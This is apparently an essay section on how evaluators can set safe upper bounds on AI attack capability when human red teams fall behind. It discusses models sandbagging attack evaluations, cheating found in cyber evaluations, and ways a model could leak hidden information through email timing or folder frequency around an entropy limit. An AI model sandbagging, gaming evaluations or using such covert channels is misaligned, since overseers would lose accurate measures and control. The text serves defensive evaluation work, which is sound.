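A simple way to make sure the team does at least as well as the model is to run the model by itself as an extra member and pool its findings with everyone else's. People can then add attacks that the model missed, but they can't make the result worse by steering the model badly. This only works if the model's solo runs get as large a budget as a real attacker could have.

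Developers can also train a model specifically to attack, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. The bound then depends on the model attacking as well as it can. The model might hold back on purpose (sandbagging), which would make the target look safer than it is. Training that rewards only successful attacks should make sandbagging less likely, but can't rule it out.

Evaluators can check whether a model is holding back by planting flaws that human experts know how to exploit. If the model misses flaws that people find easily, something is wrong. But a model that finds all of them might still hold back on attacks that no human knows about, which are the ones evaluators need it to find. Using models from several developers would help if they have different reasons to hold back, or none.

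Scores can also be too high. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to check what the model did before counting a success as an attack that would work on a real system.

Even an honest attacking model can set a bound only for models that are no better at attacking than it is, so both remedies have to be repeated with each new generation. That is expensive but feasible, because the new attacker becomes available at the same time as the model it has to match.

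### Limits on the model

Another approach is to restrict what the model can do until the human result applies again. In the debate experiments, AI lost its lead over coached debaters when researchers held it to human speed and message length. This works only if the model's advantage comes from what the limit removes. A word limit will help against a model that persuades mainly by giving people a lot of information, but it would have little effect on one that uses a few well-chosen falsehoods.

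For software attacks, AISI's token figures give a rough idea of how much delay a token limit provides. Cutting the budget from 50 million tokens to 2.5 million reduced the frontier horizon from about 14 hours to 2. That is 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the February rate. A company that runs a model on its own computers can enforce such a limit, though the model loses much of its usefulness on long tasks. Nobody can enforce it on someone who has downloaded an open-weight model. The delay will also shrink as newer models learn to solve the same tasks with fewer tokens.

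A theoretical limit lasts longer because it doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is. The entropy limit in the email-sorting example is the same for a person, today's models and any future model. But the limit can fail if its assumptions are wrong. If the model can also choose when to file each email, it could send extra information through the timing, which the calculation left out. It can also send more by changing how often it uses each folder, though it then risks detection. Evaluators face the coverage problem again, because they have to list every channel through which information could leave, but they don't have to list every trick for using those channels. For many attacks, including persuasion, nobody has a limit tight enough to be useful.

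Defenders can sometimes remove a whole class of weakness, for example by formally verifying software. Programmers write an exact specification of what the program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code meets it. If the specification rules out memory errors and the proof is sound, that code has no memory errors for an attacker to find, however many runs they make.

The proof assumes that the hardware works as described and that the specification matches what its writers intended. If the specification includes a refund rule that someone can abuse, a verified payment system would still pay out under it. A proof about one program also doesn't cover a badly configured router elsewhere on the network. Attackers will move to whatever the proof leaves out, so evaluators still need a red team to test those parts. The red team's coverage is easier to check, though, because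 there are fewer types of attack to try.

Defenders can remove a weakness without a proof. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC considers it most important to reduce the opportunities open to any capable attacker, human or AI-assisted. He advises organisations to cut unnecessary internet exposure and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor. Disconnecting a server prevents even a more capable model from attacking it over the internet.

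The remedies that don't depend on the attacker's ability should come first wherever they are available. Where they aren't, the fallback is a stronger red team. Limits on speed or budget mainly provide more time.

### Why the margin differs by domain

Evaluators could keep the human result but add a safety margin, for example by assuming a model succeeds twice as often as the best team. No single multiple works across domains. In OpenAI's prompt injection test, GPT-Red succeeded about 6.5 times as often as humans did. In the donation experiment, AI raised about 3.2 times as much extra money as professional canvassers. On the university network in 2025, the best agent scored lower than the best professional. For hidden messages, a human scheme might leak 0.5 bits while software leaks none, a difference that no multiple can account for.

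A multiple is also useless when every human attack fails, as the old ones did against GPT-5.6, because any multiple of zero is zero. The margin then has to start from the statistical upper limit on the team's success rate, though for GPT-5.6 even that limit was probably too low.

Domains also change at different speeds. METR finds similar exponential trends in several domains but very different horizons, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Evaluators who review a bound once a year should allow for the horizon to reach 5.9 times today's by the next review if it doubles every 4.7 months, or 2.8 times if it doubles every 8 months. Irregular's scores for evading security defences barely moved between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so the same allowance would probably be excessive there, at least until a new model scores much higher.

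### When to stop relying on a human team

Because forecasts vary so widely, a direct comparison between the human team and the model is a better trigger for abandoning a bound than a fixed date. Evaluators would give both the same targets, pool each side's results, and stop relying on the team once the model finds even one confirmed working attack that every member missed. The model matching the team's best member would be an earlier warning.

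If the model finds no new attacks, the 3/n rule means evaluators need about 60 independent targets to put an upper limit of 5% on the share of targets where it would find one. The comparison also doesn't show that the human team is ahead if the model's success rate is still rising when its compute budget runs out. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach has stopped growing with more compute.

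A model's time horizon could give evaluators advance notice that a human-set bound needs replacing. If the longest line of attack in the human exercise took 160 hours, they might start preparing a replacement when the model's horizon reaches 40 hours, since two more doublings would take about nine months at the February rate. But nobody can measure a 40-hour horizon reliably yet. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the 95% confidence interval for an early version of Mythos Preview as 8.5 to 55 hours. Better measurements would require timing humans on longer tasks. Paying three experts $100 an hour to complete one 40-hour task would cost $12,000.

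METR has also noted that many benchmarks based on human ability stop being useful once models get very good. A test that the model always passes can't measure how far the model has surpassed the human red team. Evaluators should treat a saturated test as a reason to suspend the bound until they have a harder test.

Evaluators should repeat the comparison with every new version of a model, even if its name hasn't changed, since a later version of Mythos Preview did twice as well as the first on The Last Ones. Full tests are expensive, but Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs cut off at a million tokens were enough to tell successive generations apart, so a test of that size could show when a full one is due. Older models should stay in the comparison, because AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, and the attack that breaks a bound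 may come from a retired model.
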